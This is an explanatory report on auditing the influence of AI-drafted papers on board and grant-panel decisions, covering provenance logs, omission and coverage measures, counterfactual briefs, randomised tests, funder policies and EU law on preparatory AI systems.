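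Discussion is most likely to correct an AI error when some members have used other sources and are willing to say what they found, and their colleagues can check it. It is most likely to spread the error when members rely on the same source without realising it and take each other's agreement as confirmation. If all seven packaging directors plan to rely on the digest, the chair would gain more by asking two of them to read the contracts than by adding an hour to the meeting.

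## How to audit influence that comes before the decision

If the chair of the packaging board wants to know after the vote what the AI system changed, she has to examine the papers the directors read and the opinions they formed. The minutes won't help her, and neither will counting coalitions, since a system that only drafts papers has no vote.

An audit of this influence could have six steps. The sequence is a synthesis, not an established standard, but several steps use methods that researchers have published for other purposes.

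| Step | What the auditor does | Where the method comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision | Writes down the question, who decides it and what will count as evidence | Published, for teaching software |
| 2. Keep a provenance record | Logs the system, prompts, sources and human edits behind the paper | Published, for automated decisions |
| 3. Compare the paper with its sources | Counts which findings reached the paper | Published, for summaries of news, reviews and medical notes |
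| 4. Compare the options | Has someone else list options from the same sources | Synthesis |
| 5. Record private positions | Asks members for their views before reading, after reading and after discussion | Synthesis, borrowing from experiments on advice |
| 6. Test against a counterfactual brief | Has someone prepare a second brief and compares what readers decide | Synthesis, borrowing from randomised trials |

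### Naming the decision

An auditor can't say what a paper left out until she knows which question it had to answer. A long-term supply contract is a missing option if the question was how the company should grow, but it is irrelevant if the question was whether to buy the competitor for £80 million. Somebody should write the question down before the drafting starts, because management could otherwise escape criticism by choosing the narrow question afterwards.

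Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026) offer a form for this, the Agency Allocation Framework, in *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* They built it for software such as tutoring programs, which decide when a student gets a hint. Researchers who use it state five things in advance, much as scientists register a study before they collect data: the decision and the people or systems that can make, veto or override it; how the software arranges the choices; what counts as evidence; who answers for mistakes; and how long they will wait before judging the consequences.

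The packaging board could fill in the form in an hour, and the entry on how the choices are arranged would probably be the most useful. In the tutoring example, the screen lets a student request a hint or try again, but doesn't offer the option of asking a teacher. The board paper similarly omits the supply contract. However, the framework doesn't explain how to find an option that nobody involved has thought of, or how to measure how much a paper omits. It also centres on the individual learner, so it has no obvious place to record what seven directors believe about each other.

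### Recording how the paper was made

A *provenance record* is a log of which system, prompt, sources and human edits produced a decision paper. For the packaging purchase, it would include the model's name and version, the deal team's instructions, each draft, each human change and the name of the executive who signed. It should also list all 4,000 documents in the data room and mark those the system opened. The unopened documents are especially important because they may be the only trace of the supply contract.

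Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, sets out what such a log should contain. His schema's six groups of fields cover a decision's context, logic, boundaries, signs of quality, any human override, and timing. He developed it for systems such as fraud detection, and he acknowledges that a trace records only the information the system received, which may not be all it needed. The packaging company's trace could be complete and still omit the supply contract if nobody had uploaded the folder containing it. A trace also can't show whether a manager checked a summary carefully or approved it without reading it.

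By Solozobov's own coding, a system of fixed rules fills five of the six groups automatically, while a network of AI agents that delegate work to each other fills none. The comparison is analytical and excludes simpler arrangements, so a single chatbot that drafts one paper may do somewhat better than the network. But a company that moves from one chatbot to a team of agents would probably have to log much more to get the same record.

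In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) works out what the usual protections for a log can prove. A *hash*, a digital fingerprint of a file, can show that the stored file still matches the original, but not that its contents are true. A digital signature links a record to someone's key but doesn't show that the person understood what they signed, and a recorded approval doesn't show that the approval was wise.

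Brömme also proposes measuring how complete the log is by dividing the number of required events it contains by the number it should contain. If the company's rules require 12 records for a board paper and the log contains nine of them, its coverage is 75%. The auditor needs a list of required records that somebody wrote independently of the log, because if she works out the number from the log itself, she gets nine out of nine and misses the gap. Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out a conversation in a corridor or a query on a director's phone. Brömme's model is conceptual, and he hasn't tested it on a working system.

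*The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, September 2026) proposes a more compact record, the *decision receipt*. Gupta imagines two customers whose AI agents book the same hotel. One customer wants quiet and the other wants to be near a meeting, but the bookings look identical, so the hotel can't tell whether to pay for soundproofing or transport links. Similarly, the packaging board's minutes show four identical votes against the purchase, although two directors voted that way because of the price and two because of the customer.

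A receipt records separately what someone did, what they told the AI agent they wanted, what the agent inferred, and what outcome they later confirmed. It also states which decision it is for and what information is missing. On a board, it would keep a chatbot's guess that a director is comfortable with the risk from being mistaken for her own opinion. It wouldn't reveal the cancellation clause, because it lists only the gaps that somebody has noticed.

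Gupta tested only one field of the receipt, on invented customers. Language models' reports of each customer's main preference settled three of nine product comparisons, while records of the customers' choices settled none. A simple program that copied the stated preferences settled seven. A board that wants to know why its directors voted as they did should therefore keep the directors' own words rather than an AI system's account of them.

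### Comparing the paper with its sources

Suppose an auditor reads the data room and lists 24 separate findings that bear on the purchase, 12 favourable and 12 adverse. The board paper includes nine of the favourable findings and four of the adverse ones. *Coverage* is the share of each side's findings that the paper includes, so it is 9 ÷ 12 = 75% for the favourable findings and 4 ÷ 12 = 33% for the adverse ones.

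Counting only the findings in the paper would be misleading, because there is more to say for a good deal than for a bad one. If the data room had contained 18 favourable findings and eight adverse ones, the same paper would have been short but balanced, covering 50% of each.

*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate version of this measure, called Equal Coverage. It uses a language model to estimate how likely each source document is to support each sentence of a summary, then compares the average for each side with the average for all documents. With simple counts, the packaging paper covers 13 of the 24 findings, or 54%. Each side's coverage differs from that by 21 percentage points, so the paper scores 21. It would score zero if it covered the same share of each side's findings.

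Their measure also accounts for repetition. If five letters in the data room make the same complaint about late deliveries, one sentence in the paper can cover all five. Under an older measure, the paper would have had to repeat the complaint to be rated fair.

A single paper can be uneven by chance. If a drafter picked 13 of the 24 findings at random, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about 10% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore have a second measure, Coverage Parity, which shows whether a system favours the same side across many summaries. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) uses both measures to evaluate systems. Suppose the packaging board receives ten papers a year, each with a gap of about 42 points. If five lean towards approval and five against it, the drafting is careless. If all ten lean towards approval,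 the chair should suspect a consistent slant, because ten papers would all lean the same way by chance only about once in 500 years.

Someone still has to identify the findings that were left out, and hospitals have a similar problem with AI summaries of patients' notes. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 such summaries in which doctors flagged 46 omissions and only five invented details. The researchers trained a program on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in the notes a doctor would include in a summary. For a new patient, the program picks the 100 sentences that seem most important, and a language model checks whether the AI summary covers each one. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs at most 13 cents per summary.

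Two doctors then reviewed 250 of the omissions the program flagged, ten for each of 25 summaries. In 56% of cases, at least one doctor considered the omission clinically meaningful. The doctors didn't search each patient's whole record for omissions the program had missed, so the test doesn't show how many there were.

A company could estimate the second number by having someone read a random sample of the data room. Reading 400 of the 4,000 documents at ten minutes each would take about 67 hours. If 20 documents contained important findings that the paper had left out, the sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one, so sampling is a good way to detect repeated omissions. It is a poor way to find one rare document, such as a supply contract on which everything depends, because the sample would have only a 10% chance of including it.

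An auditor worried about a particular fact can test whether the summary depends on it. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes one fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and keeps the summary the same. A language model then calculates how likely it would be to write that summary from each version. If the summary uses the fact, the likelihood should be lower with the altered source.

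The method was tested on 80 pairs of summaries, in which one summary included a fact and the other omitted it. It ranked a summary with an omission as more suspicious than one with no omission 76% to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After a correction for harmless rewording, this fell to between 59% and 62%. An auditor can therefore use the method to decide where to look, but not to prove that a paper omits something.

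The packaging company could try a cruder version that doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. The auditor would edit a copy of the contract so that the big customer can't cancel, then have the system summarise both versions several times. If it calls the customer base "stable" just as often for both, that description doesn't depend on the clause.

### Who decides which findings count

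Coverage depends on the list of findings, so the person who writes the list can change the result without changing the paper. A finding is *material* if it could reasonably affect the decision. For example, the deal team might review the auditor's list and say that the eight missing adverse findings were too minor to include.

| Who judges what is material | Favourable findings covered | Adverse findings covered |
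|---|---|---|
| Independent auditor | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Deal team | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |

By the deal team's count, the paper leans against the purchase. The team may honestly believe this, since people who have worked on a deal for three months have usually found an answer to every objection. An opponent of the deal could skew the count the other way by listing the customer's right to cancel as three separate findings.

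Even neutral experts disagree about what is material. In the study by Lin and colleagues, both doctors considered an omission meaningful in only 28% of cases, while at least one did in twice as many. The doctors had no stake in the summaries, but they knew the patients only from the notes. Directors who know the business might agree more often, though they may also overlook the same things.

Letting software judge materiality doesn't remove the bias. The hospital program was trained to judge what matters from summaries doctors had written, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that those summaries may leave out important information. If management had routinely left customers' complaints out of a company's board packs, a similar program trained on those packs would treat complaints as immaterial.

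At least two people should therefore list the material findings before they see the paper, and at least one of them should have no interest in whether the purchase goes ahead. They should also finish before anyone knows how the purchase turned out, because the cancellation clause will look much more important after the customer has left. The auditor can then report coverage under each person's list. If the gap is 42 points on one list and 35 on the other, the disagreement hardly matters. If the gap favours opposite sides on the two lists, the dispute is about which findings are material, not how the paper was drafted.

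Coverage also gives every finding the same weight. A paper that omits only the cancellation clause could still score 100% on the 12 favourable findings and 92% on the 12 adverse ones. Each person who lists the findings should therefore also mark the few most likely to change a director's vote, and the auditor should report separately whether the paper included them.

### Options the paper left out

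To check the options, the company asks someone who hasn't read the paper to write their own list from the question and the sources. That person shouldn't use the AI system that drafted the paper, or the two lists may have the same gaps. The auditor then merges options that differ only in name.

*Option coverage* is the share of workable options on the independent list that also appear in the paper. Suppose the independent list has five workable options: buy at £80 million, decline, take a £45 million stake, sign a supply contract, or make an offer conditional on the customer agreeing to stay. If the paper includes only the first two, its option coverage is 40%. The auditor should also count workable options that appear only in the paper, because they are evidence that the AI system widened the choice.

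This percentage only counts options, so it can't show whether the paper left out the one most directors would have chosen. To check, the auditor can ask the directors to rank the combined list privately, preferably before the vote, while they can still choose an option the paper left out.

Comparing the lists of two independent drafters can also help estimate how many options both have missed. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. If one drafter lists five options and another lists six, and three appear on both lists, the estimated total is 5 × 6 ÷ 3 = 10. Together the drafters have found eight, so perhaps two are missing. The estimate is very rough with such small numbers, and it is too low if the drafters think alike. Two people who asked the same chatbot might produce identical lists, and the estimate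 would then be zero missing options even if they had missed several.

### What members thought, and when

To find out whether a slanted paper affected anybody, the auditor asks each director the same few questions before she reads the paper, after she reads it and after the discussion. The questions should cover what she would do, how likely she thinks the key facts are to be true, and what she expects her colleagues to do. The seven packaging directors might answer as follows.

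| | Directors who would buy | Average estimate of the chance that the customer stays | Average guess at how many directors would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 3 | 60% | 3 |
| After reading | 3 | 60% | 5 |
| After discussion | 5 | 60% | 5 |

These answers suggest that the paper made directors expect their colleagues to approve the purchase, although it convinced nobody that the customer would stay. Two directors then changed sides in the meeting, perhaps to join what they thought was the majority. If the auditor had asked only about the vote, she would have attributed their change to the discussion. She also needs the individual answers, because a total of three could hide one director who switched to yes and another who switched to no.

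Tsuchiya and Baba used a simpler version of this design, in which people answered a question, read AI advice and answered again. On a real board, a director who has written down "no" may feel obliged to defend it. To test for this, the auditor could skip the first round for a random half of the decisions and check whether directors then change their minds more easily.

Directors read papers to learn, and a good paper should persuade some of them, so a change of mind after reading doesn't show that the AI system did anything wrong. To separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the drafting, the auditor needs to know what the directors would have thought after reading a different paper about the same purchase.

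### A second brief

A *counterfactual brief* is a second brief on the same matter, prepared without the AI system or with a different one, to estimate what the first brief changed. The second brief's drafter should have the same question, sources and page limit as the AI system. The auditor then removes anything that shows who wrote each brief and compares the two briefs' coverage, options and wording.

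Two competent people would also write different briefs, so a difference between the AI brief and a human one proves little by itself. The company should commission two human briefs at least once to see how much they normally differ. If the AI brief and a human one disagree about whether to include six of the 24 findings, and two human briefs disagree about five, the AI system has changed little more than a different employee would have.

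People should make the comparison, or at least check it. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human reviewers gave AI-written and human-written research proposals similar scores, averaging about 3.5. AI reviewers scored the AI-written proposals roughly one point higher. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, gave them an average of 4.47, compared with 3.59 for the human-written ones. Using another company's model as the judge may not help, because the AI reviewers favoured AI-style writing in general, not just writing from their own model family.

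The auditor could give the AI brief to four directors and the human brief to the other three, then compare their private positions. But Mondaq's commentary on AI in the boardroom warns that directors who read different summaries may debate less effectively and later disagree about what the board decided. To reduce that risk, the auditor could record the private positions and then give everyone both briefs before the meeting. With only seven directors, though, the auditor can't tell whether a difference between the groups comes from the briefs or from the directors themselves.

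### Testing 200 proposals

A research funder makes enough decisions to run a randomized test. Suppose it randomly assigns AI-written summaries to 100 of 200 borderline proposals and human-written summaries to the other 100. The panel funds 38 of the first group and 30 of the second, a difference of eight percentage points.

The margin of error on that difference is 1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 100 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100), or about 13 points. The 95% interval runs from about −5 to +21, so the AI summaries may have slightly hurt the proposals, made no difference or given them a large advantage. The funder shouldn't conclude that the summaries had no effect, because a test of this size would detect a true eight-point difference only about 22% of the time.

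To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the funder would need about (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.38 × 0.62 + 0.30 × 0.70) ÷ 0.08² ≈ 550 proposals in each group. Having two panels judge the same proposals, only one of them with AI summaries, as suggested earlier, could save effort because differences in proposal quality would matter less. If the panels disagreed on a fifth of the proposals, about 245 proposals would be enough. If they agreed no more often than chance, which is possible with borderline cases, the funder would still need about 550 proposals, so this design would save no effort.

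If the budget covers exactly 68 of the 200 proposals, every extra award to a proposal with an AI summary takes one away from a proposal with a human summary. The eight-point difference then measures the advantage that proposals with AI summaries have over the others in competing for awards. Giving all 200 proposals AI summaries wouldn't increase the number of awards, though it might change who gets them. The panel should therefore score each proposal before it considers the budget.

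The organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, have already run a related experiment, described in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). The reviewers in it were willing to work under either a conservative or a permissive policy on language models, and the researchers randomly assigned 1,008 of them to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive one. They then compared the two groups' reviews of the same paper, across 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. A grant agency could copy this design. But the researchers note that the eligible reviewers were not representative of all reviewers, and an agency that used only volunteers would have the same problem.

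When funders use AI to score proposals, not just summarize them, an audit should follow both the high-scoring and the low-scoring proposals. According to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), the Spanish foundation la Caixa has language models score proposals and sends the lowest-scoring ones to human experts for a quick review. If the language model and two reviewers all judge a proposal weak, the foundation rejects it without a full review. Experts who know they receive only low-scoring proposals may expect them to be weak. The foundation could test for this by mixing in some randomly chosen higher-scoring proposals without telling the experts which they are.

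### Ten decisions a year

At ten major decisions a year, the packaging board would need 110 years to collect 1,100. It can still check the coverage and options in every paper, since those checks don't depend on how the board votes. To learn how the papers affect votes, it would need votes from people other than its own directors.

One way is to use *shadow panels*, groups of people with similar experience who decide the same question but whose decisions don't affect the company. Some panels could read the AI brief and others the human one. If 20 panels of each kind considered the purchase, and 15 approved it after reading the AI brief and seven after reading the human one, the board would have good evidence that the brief mattered in this case. The board would have to repeat the test with other purchases before drawing a general conclusion. Members of a shadow panel risk nothing if they are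 wrong, so they may read less carefully than directors would.

The company could also give panels old decisions to replay, which avoids delaying a live one. It would have to choose decisions whose outcome the panel members don't know, or disguise the companies involved. The outcome may also be in the AI system's training data. If a famous 2019 acquisition failed, for example, a language model trained on reports of the failure could summarise the original papers much more cautiously than a model trained before it. Internal decisions that never became public are safer.

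A test can also use a more sensitive measure than the vote. A board that goes from four votes in favour to seven has approved the purchase both times, although three directors changed their minds. Asking each director privately to estimate the chance that the customer will stay would reveal much smaller shifts in opinion. Researchers could then use dozens of panels to detect an effect that would take hundreds to detect from votes alone.

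### When a court can read the log

A court or regulator might one day demand any record in the audit. According to Mondaq's commentary for Australian boards, this could include transcripts of meetings and the questions directors ask an AI system about their papers. The commentary also warns that directors may censor themselves if they know every word is on record. If an audit made directors afraid to admit doubts, it would harm the discussion it was meant to protect.

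The first concern is realistic. In the Krafton case, a court used the chief executive's chatbot sessions as evidence against him. The second is plausible but has weaker evidence, since the commentary cites no data on self-censorship. People objected to recording board meetings on these grounds long before AI.

Most of the audit doesn't require a transcript or any director's private questions. The first four steps concern how staff prepared the paper, and a court could often already demand the staff's drafts and emails. Logging the prompts adds to those records but reveals little about what any director thinks.

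Private positions are more sensitive. An outside person could collect them, give the chair only the totals and delete the individual answers on a schedule the board sets in advance. The company would have to stop deleting them once it expected a lawsuit, because destroying evidence at that point could be a serious offence. Totals give limited protection on a small board, where a six-to-one result may identify the dissenter. Having lawyers commission the audit may keep parts of it confidential in some countries, but directors shouldn't rely on this. A board that is still worried could record private positions only on shadow panels, though it would learn less about its own members.

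Records can also protect directors. If a director asked the company's system whether the big customer could cancel and got the answer no, the log would show that she had made a reasonable inquiry. Without the log, a court might see only that she voted for the purchase and never mentioned the customer in the meeting.

### AI use that nobody records

If a director photographs a page of the board pack and asks the chatbot on her phone about it, the company's log will have no record of it. Mondaq's commentary reports frequent calls about people using AI in board work without others' knowledge or consent. An auditor who relies only on the provenance record might miss AI use outside the official system, even if it changed votes.

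She can ask directors what they used, preferably in the same private questionnaire that records their positions, though some will forget or prefer not to say. In the ICML experiment, researchers also ran some reviews through a program that detects AI-written text. This can help when members write something, but a director who only reads a chatbot's summary produces no text to check. Detection programs also make mistakes, so a positive result is a reason to ask the member about AI use but isn't enough to support an accusation.

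Private positions may also reveal a shared source. If three directors give the same wrong figure for the customer's share of sales, and it appears in none of the official papers, they probably got it from the same place. The chair can then ask whether that was a chatbot, a newspaper, a conversation over lunch or something else.

A randomised test still works when some people secretly use AI, but it becomes less sensitive. Suppose AI summaries change the funding rate by eight percentage points, and reviewers privately make AI summaries, with the same effect, for 40% of the proposals in the human-summary group. The funder would then see a difference of only about five points and would need more than 1,500 proposals in each group to detect it reliably. If all reviewers used AI privately, the two groups would have the same funding rate, and the funder might wrongly conclude that AI had no influence.

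## What rules boards, panels and committees could adopt

If an audit shows that the packaging board's papers keep leaning towards approval, the chair needs rules for how staff and directors prepare the next decision. Rules can protect the evidence members receive, the options they choose from, or the opinions they form before the meeting. They can also specify who controls the AI system. All of them require time or money, and for most of them the evidence that they work is indirect.

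### Labels, sources and a signature

A board could require every board paper to state which parts an AI system drafted. Research funders already ask applicants for something similar. Cancer Research UK's *Use of generative AI in funding applications* asks them to name the model and software and to explain how they generated the content, for instance by listing the prompt. Providing the same details for a board paper would take a few minutes.

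A label alone probably won't protect members' judgment. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, warning people about the bias didn't stop the assistant from shifting their views. A label may also make members discount an accurate paragraph, since players in the shape-description game were less willing to adopt wording they thought came from an AI. Labels are more useful for showing a director what to check.

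A director can check a claim only if staff attach the source. Suppose a board paper makes 40 factual claims, and staff spend five minutes linking each one to its source, which takes a little over three hours in all. If each of the seven directors then checks three claims at random, there is a 42% chance that somebody checks a given false claim. If the chair divides the same 21 checks so that no two directors check the same claim, the chance rises to 53%. Six checks each, divided the same way, would cover all 40 claims.

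Links don't help readers notice a clause that the paper never mentions, so the paper could end with a short list of what nobody has read or asked, such as "We have not contacted the largest customer." That would keep some of the doubt that summaries tend to remove. Management may not want to disclose these gaps, and a long list of trivial ones would make the important ones hard to find.

Mondaq's commentary for Australian boards recommends that people who use AI to draft board papers follow set rules for reviewing the drafts, and warrant to the directors that they have done so. The board can then hold them responsible for the review. The commentary does not test whether this improves the papers, and staff could easily paste the same warranty under every paper. A warranty that describes the work, such as "I read the 20 largest customer contracts myself", is harder to sign without having done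 the work.

### Rejected options and new ones

The easiest way to protect the range of options a board considers is to list the alternatives the drafters rejected, with a reason for each. The packaging paper might explain that the deal team dropped the £45 million stake because the seller wanted to sell the whole company. A director who knew the seller could dispute that. The list would take half a page, but it might tempt directors to reopen questions that staff had settled properly. It also can't include options that nobody thought of, such as a supply contract.

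Giving members the right to add options would help with some of these gaps, but the board also needs a suitable way of voting. Suppose the seven directors whose ideal investments in the competitor ranged from nothing to £80 million have one vote each and choose between £0, £45 million and £80 million. The £45 million stake wins with three votes, against two for each of the others. If a director then adds £50 million and one supporter of the £45 million stake switches to it, the three original options tie on two votes each.

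The board can avoid this by comparing the options two at a time, since £45 million beats each of the others. It should choose the voting method before anyone knows which options are on the list. It should also set a deadline for adding options, so that nobody has to vote on a proposal they first saw that morning.

A grant panel could give its members a similar right when staff or software remove weak proposals before it meets. If each of 12 panellists may call back two proposals, the panel will have at most 24 extra proposals to read.

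The evidence for these rights comes mainly from theory. Plott and Levine's experiments showed that an agenda can change what a group chooses, but they didn't test whether a right to add options corrects a bad agenda. The right is also of little use to a member who knows only what is in the briefing paper.

### First views and different tools

The chair can protect members' own opinions by collecting a private note from each of them before anyone opens an AI summary. Members should write how they would vote and what they know that the others may not, because groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Writing the note would take about ten minutes. A director who knows nothing about pension debts, for example, should leave any question about them blank. A court might also demand the notes.

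The Habermas Machine experiments began with private opinions but didn't compare groups that wrote first with groups that didn't. The case for private notes therefore rests on the research into unshared information and on the arithmetic of independent mistakes. Both are good reasons to try private notes, but they don't prove that the notes improve a board's decisions.

Members could also use different AI tools, since Atwell and Twyman's crowds did better when people chose their own aids. A board could approve three tools and let directors choose, then check that they hadn't all chosen the same one. Each tool would need a licence and a security review, and directors who had read different summaries might find it harder to debate. Two products may also run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

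### Who writes the prompt

The person who instructs the AI system influences the paper before the system processes any documents. In most companies that person works for management, which knows the business and can recognise answers that make no sense, but also wants the board to approve its proposal. A company secretary usually has less at stake in a particular deal but may report to the chief executive, and the court in *ASIC v Bekier* found that Star's company secretary had failed the board. A chair is more independent of management but has less time and may have other aims.

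Dividing the work of instructing the AI system among the board, management and the secretary seems better than giving it all to one of them. The board could approve a standing instruction for each kind of decision, management could add the facts of the case, and the secretary could log every change. Any director could then run her own queries on the same archive. For acquisitions, the standing instruction might tell the system to report every cancellation right held by a customer that accounts for more than 5% of sales, and to list what nobody had checked.

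The group should also keep the reader's name and preferences out of the prompt, because AlgorithmWatch's tests showed that such details can change the answer. Romasanta and colleagues found that the order of the options also matters, so the secretary could run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time.

These precautions would take a few hours a year and a few minutes per paper. The tests behind them show that the wording of a prompt matters, but they don't show who should write it. Anything a standing instruction overlooks will be missing from every paper, so somebody who didn't write it should revise it each year.

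### What professional guidance covers

Recent guidance for boards covers secrecy and records much more than options. *Digital Boardroom Governance*, dated 9 November 2026, is a guidance note from the Chartered Governance Institute, the professional body for company secretaries in the United Kingdom and Ireland. In its summary, the institute asks who owns a meeting transcript, whether boards should record their meetings at all, and which version counts if the recording, transcript and minutes differ. The note also covers board papers and transparency, and its basic position is that the duties of those who govern are the same in a digital boardroom.

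*Faster, Smarter, Safer?* (2026), an article by the British law firm Lewis Silkin, recommends the institute's note and gives boards ten tips. The first is to adopt a board-approved protocol that states which tools directors may use, for what purposes, and what they must never upload. Another is to treat AI outputs as first drafts, because they can contain errors and omissions. Most of the rest concern confidentiality, transcripts and legal privilege (the rule that lets a company keep its lawyers' advice from opponents in court). No tip covers who sets the prompt or lists the options.

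Mondaq's commentary for American boards addresses the problem more directly. It argues that an AI tool that selects and frames what directors rely on becomes part of the board's own reporting system, and so needs the same discipline the board expects from management, with approved tools, defined controls and regular reviews. Its suggested policy would cover permitted and prohibited uses, access, human checks, and when to delete drafts and transcripts. In Australia, the law firm Corrs recommends a formal policy covering directors' own use of AI and its use in preparing their papers. Corrs also expects insurers who cover directors against lawsuits to ask more pointed questions about how risks reach the board, which might persuade some companies sooner than a guidance note would.

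Lewis Silkin recommends deleting transcripts used to write minutes once the minutes are approved, but an auditor needs to see how a paper was produced. A company can largely satisfy both by deleting transcripts of the discussion and keeping the prompts, sources and edits behind each paper. It should also keep its lawyers' advice out of public chatbots. According to Lewis Silkin, a British tribunal found in 2026 that uploading confidential documents to a public AI tool had put them in the public domain and waived privilege.

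### What funders allow

Research funders have stricter rules, at least for reviewers. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the public body that funds much of British research. Its *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* lets reviewers and panellists use generative AI only to improve the language of their assessments. They may not enter any part of an application into an AI system, or ask the system to understand, summarise or evaluate it.

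The Australian Research Council's *ARC releases updated policy on the use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar rule, in force since 28 April 2026, which allows AI to help with grammar, spelling, formatting and readability. The council will ask assessors about their use of AI and may remove an assessment if it suspects improper use, according to Digital Watch's *Generative AI policy updated by Australian Research Council*. The Academy of Medical Sciences, a British funder, tells its panel members not to use AI in any part of the review.

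Funders adopted these rules largely to protect applicants' ideas and to get the expert's own judgment. The rules also make it less likely that three reviewers will all repeat one chatbot's verdict. But they exclude some useful help. In the randomised conference trial, AI comments on reviewers' drafts made the reviews more informative, and such comments go well beyond improving the language.

The same funders leave themselves more freedom. In the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, revised in June 2026, UKRI, Wellcome and five other organisations say that they don't use generative AI to make funding decisions but may use secure tools to "process" applications. They don't define "process", which could mean sorting proposals by subject or writing the summaries that a panel reads. A panellist who isn't allowed to ask for an AI summary might therefore still receive one from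 the funder.

The University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation* sets a similar limit. For the REF, the national assessment of university research, it allows AI to help model the university's submission and edit drafts, but only the responsible groups may decide what to submit. A model of the submission could easily influence that decision. The Lister Institute's *AI policy* has a more useful scope for this purpose because it covers staff, trustees and contractors as well as reviewers, and applies to the institute's administrative work.

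UKRI may soon use AI more directly. Its plans from October 2026 include a trial that will compare AI's conclusions about past applications with the panels' actual decisions. This is a safe first step because it can't affect anyone's grant. However, past panels weren't always right, so agreement with them doesn't prove that the system is good. The trial also can't show how panellists would react to an AI assessment. UKRI is separately testing whether its own staff can reject some applications before review, which gives those staff a great deal of power whether or not they use AI.

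### When the law treats preparation as a decision

European law has already dealt with a company that prepared information for decisions but claimed not to make them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders scores that predict whether a person will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how the agency had scored her, it gave only a broad outline and said that its customers made the decisions.

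EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. In case C-634/21, the CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, held that a credit score was itself such a decision where it played a determining role in the bank's lending decision. A German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the applicant's score was low.

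The judges also saw how a preparer could otherwise escape the rule. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes their concern about a gap in legal protection if the score counted only as a "preparatory act". The German court had explained that the agency wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it lacked the information. A board that approves an AI system's ranking without seeing how the system produced it is in a similar position to the bank.

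The ruling won't help the packaging board, because it protects individuals and the purchase is not a decision about anyone's personal data. It could matter more to a grant panel in the EU. If individual researchers who got a low score from a model were almost always rejected, one of them could argue that the model had made the decision. That argument would extend the ruling beyond credit, and a court might not accept it.

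The EU AI Act deals more directly with AI used to prepare decisions. It imposes extra duties on high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Article 6(3) exempts some of these systems if they pose no significant risk, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists four grounds for the exemption, one of which is that the system performs "a preparatory task" for an assessment in a sensitive area such as hiring.

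Preparation can strongly influence an outcome, so the meaning of "preparatory" matters. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) explains how the Commission interprets the term in its draft guidelines from May 2026. Indexing, searching and linking data can qualify. A system that recommends a particular outcome or evaluates a case may be too close to the final decision. The Commission would also assess connected systems as a whole, so a company couldn't avoid the rules by splitting one influential system into several preparatory ones.

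An EU company choosing a new chief executive might therefore use an exempt tool to make applications searchable, but a tool that ranks the candidates would normally be high-risk. William Fry, an Irish law firm, notes that a system that profiles people is never exempt, and that the provider assesses its own system and registers it in an EU database. An ordinary chatbot can also count as high-risk under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't clearly exclude high-risk uses.

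The guidelines aren't binding, even in final form. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a blog post by the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 6(3) unchanged. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Union, 2026) delayed the rules for high-risk systems in the listed sensitive areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Commission had also wanted to stop requiring providers to register exempt systems (Fernández Hernández, *Modificacion del RIA*, 2025), but the final law kept registration and only shortened the form.

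The listed uses do not include buying a competitor, choosing which research to fund, or choosing a parliamentary committee's inquiries. Most decisions that boards and committees make as groups will therefore remain outside these rules.

### If only humans may vote

RAND's Moon and Boudreaux want policymakers to consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions, the groups whose votes are enough to settle a decision, in high-stakes fields such as democratic governance, military uses of AI and critical infrastructure. A strict threshold would stop an institution from handing its votes to AI systems, but it wouldn't limit how much an AI system could influence members by drafting the paper they read before voting.

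Suppose the packaging company bans AI from voting, and the seven directors again have ideal investments of £0, £20 million, £30 million, £45 million, £60 million, £75 million and £80 million. The AI-drafted paper gives them a single amount to accept or reject. A director prefers that amount to investing nothing if it is less than twice her ideal.

At £89 million, this is true of the four directors whose ideal investment is £45 million or more, so the board approves by four votes to three. It has invested £9 million more than any director wanted, even though every voter was human. The drafter could get any smaller amount approved in the same way. If one director could add £45 million to the list, that option would beat £89 million by five votes to two. For this board, the right to add an option would limit the drafter's influence far more than the ban on AI votes does.

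A participation threshold would be more useful if it also applied to preparation. A company could require people to list the options and sample the source documents, as an auditor would, before the paper goes out. This takes extra work, so it makes sense to require it only for decisions that are large or hard to reverse.

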